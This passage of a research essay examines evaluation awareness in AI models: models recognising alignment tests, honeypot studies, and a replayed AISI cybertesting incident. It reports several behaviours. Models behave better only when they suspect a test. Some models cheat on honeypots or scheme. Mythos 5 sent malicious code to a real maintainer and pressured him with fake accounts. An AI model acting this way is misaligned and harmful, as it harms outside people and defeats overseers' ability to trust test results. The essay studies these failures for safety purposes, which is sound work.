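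AI models seem to be getting better at recognising tests. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, a METR research note, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had AI agents investigate 19 alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as intended, and 36 capability evaluations. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a *honeypot*, a trap that offers a chance to misbehave. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

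METR compared two kinds of test, so its result does not measure how much tests differ from real use. The result is still worrying, because a model that can recognise alignment tests could behave well only in them. Even if models had failed to tell the two kinds apart, the result would have been only slightly reassuring, because both kinds might still look different from real use.

What models write about being tested is easier to collect than their internal states, but it needs a baseline. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model mentions being tested in safety evaluations and in real traffic. The rates were similar except on one evaluation, which used jailbreaks, prompts meant to get a model to break its safety rules. If a model mentioned testing in 30% of tests and 5% of real cases, the distance would be at least 0.25. Equal rates give no such minimum, but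 they don't show that the distance is small either, because the absence of a mention is not evidence that the model is unaware of the test, as the report cautions.

### Replaying a real incident

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on a hacking challenge, and some of them took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 10 such runs out of 122. Nine of those runs were among the 43 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

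Mythos 5 had described the real people it was targeting as simulated, mistaking them for part of a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether that mistake explained the attack. They summarized the original run up to just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue with simulated tools.

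With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But even with 16 additions, it attacked in every sample. When the researchers also explicitly told it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. Asking a model what it would be wrong to do is itself a test, which a model can easily tell apart from doing the work.

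Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
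| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The two zeros in the table are hard to compare. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might go further where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, which is a better reason. But Anthropic's newer models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether better alignment or greater awareness had lowered their attack rates.

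In only 2% of runs did Mythos 5 raise the suspicion that it was being tested, but when asked afterwards what the evaluation was for, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers, so 45% may overstate how often it had recognized the test. Still, anyone relying on its unprompted reasoning would have thought it was almost never aware of being tested.

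GPT-6 Astra's result is harder to interpret because the model showed a different kind of awareness. In 89% of runs, its reasoning correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. If it attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt, the 32% may overestimate how often it would attack real people. But the attacks were outside its instructions, and Mythos 5 had shown that a model can believe its targets are simulated when they are not. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation. That seems right, because suspecting an alignment test gives a model a reason to behave well, which weakens good behavior as evidence more than bad behavior.

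### Acting differently because of a test

The best way to find out whether awareness changes behavior is to vary only what a model knows. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a honeypot task, stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2 fell by 27 points, from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell by only 4 points, from 57% to 53%. The line made the two versions of the task perfectly distinguishable, so the distance between them was 1 and the bound allowed a difference of any size.

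These figures come from a single task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had unintended flaws, so its very low cheating rate on most of peralice's honeypots may not carry over to other work.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. They found a gap in the opposite direction, with all six models making the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose improved its results if the stated purpose was correct and worsened them if it was wrong.

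A model that knows it is being tested may still not know how to do well on the test. This could explain why peralice's extra line had such a large effect on Fable 5.2, since the line mentioned behavior as well as a benchmark. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence can therefore also look worse than it is.

Earlier models often showed no gap of this kind. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only 5 of 25 models had a *compliance gap* above 1%, meaning that they complied with requests more or less often depending on the context they inferred. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that mentioning a test had only a limited effect on behavior. Neither result is much evidence about models released since, especially if the change from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is typical.

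Developers now report evaluation awareness in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for internal signs that the model was treating an audit as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. It found these signs in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

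The card gives little indication of whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. Suppose a model misbehaved in 1% of its audits, and awareness shaped its choices in 43% of them. Without that awareness, the rate could have stayed at 1%, if awareness had changed only the model's tone, or been as high as 44%, if the model would have misbehaved in every affected audit. An experiment that suppressed the awareness, or one like peralice's, could narrow this range.

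### Reducing the distance

Once failures under test are rare, making them rarer hardly lowers the ceiling. With a distance of 0.9, cutting the failure rate under test from 1% to 0.1% lowers the ceiling only from 91% to 90.1%. Keeping the failure rate at 1% and cutting the distance to 0.2 lowers the ceiling to 21%.

One approach is to make tests more realistic. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) placed honeypots in the code that Google's alignment researchers use. Google's Gemini models did not *scheme* (covertly pursue goals of their own) unless the researchers' prompts gave them a hidden goal or encouraged them to act more independently. The models showed few signs of evaluation awareness, and those usually came from the added prompts rather than the environment. This is better evidence than the same result in an invented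 company would be, but it covers only one kind of work. *AutoHoney*, also from Google DeepMind, automated the method and applied it to four codebases in real use, with models that the researchers had given conflicting goals. Awareness usually suppressed scheming, though some models schemed after recognising the test.

A honeypot has to offer an opportunity to misbehave. This does not necessarily reveal that it is a test, even though such opportunities are rare in ordinary work. Suppose one real task in a thousand offers one, and a model handles 10,000 real tasks for every honeypot. It then encounters ten real opportunities for every planted one. The tester has to make the planted opportunities more like the real ones, which requires knowing what real ones look like.

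Making a test realistic can make it dangerous. AISI had given its agents open internet access because a human attacker would have it, and that access let Mythos 5 reach real people. AISI has since decided to restrict network access and to monitor tests as they run. Each restriction may also give the agent a clue that it is being tested, so safety and realism can conflict.

A tester can instead replay real traffic by having a new model continue from the record of a past task. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulated deployment among the company's methods. The test closely resembles real use at first because it starts from real events. It becomes less realistic once the model acts, since the tester has to invent how other people and computers respond. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays of the July incident because it suspected a simulation too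 often. Old records also come from earlier users working with earlier models, and using them raises privacy questions.

Sampling from actual use removes the gap between test conditions and normal conditions, provided that the measured party cannot tell which cases will be checked. Unannounced audits of schools and vendors rely on this principle. The road tests of Volkswagen's cars came close to such sampling, because the software looked for the official test and treated everything else as normal driving. A week after it accused Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would screen for such software as part of its routine oversight.

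Sampling from real use finds failures only after they have happened, and finding rare ones takes a large sample. If one task in 10,000 leads to a serious failure, a reviewer has to check about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and also has to recognize it. A developer can limit the harm by first releasing a model to its own staff and checking their use of it. However, the model may be able to distinguish staff from the public, so its behavior with staff may not match its behavior with the public.

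*Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) proposes reducing the distance by making real use look more like a test. The proposal is aimed at an AI system that behaves well by default and misbehaves only when it is sure that a situation is real. This is the last row of the earlier table, where signs of real use do the most damage, so removing those signs would lower the ceiling even if the tests stayed the same. However, a system also needs to know when its actions have real consequences. Mythos 5 attacked a real maintainer while describing him as simulated, and more doubt about what is real could make such mistakes more common.
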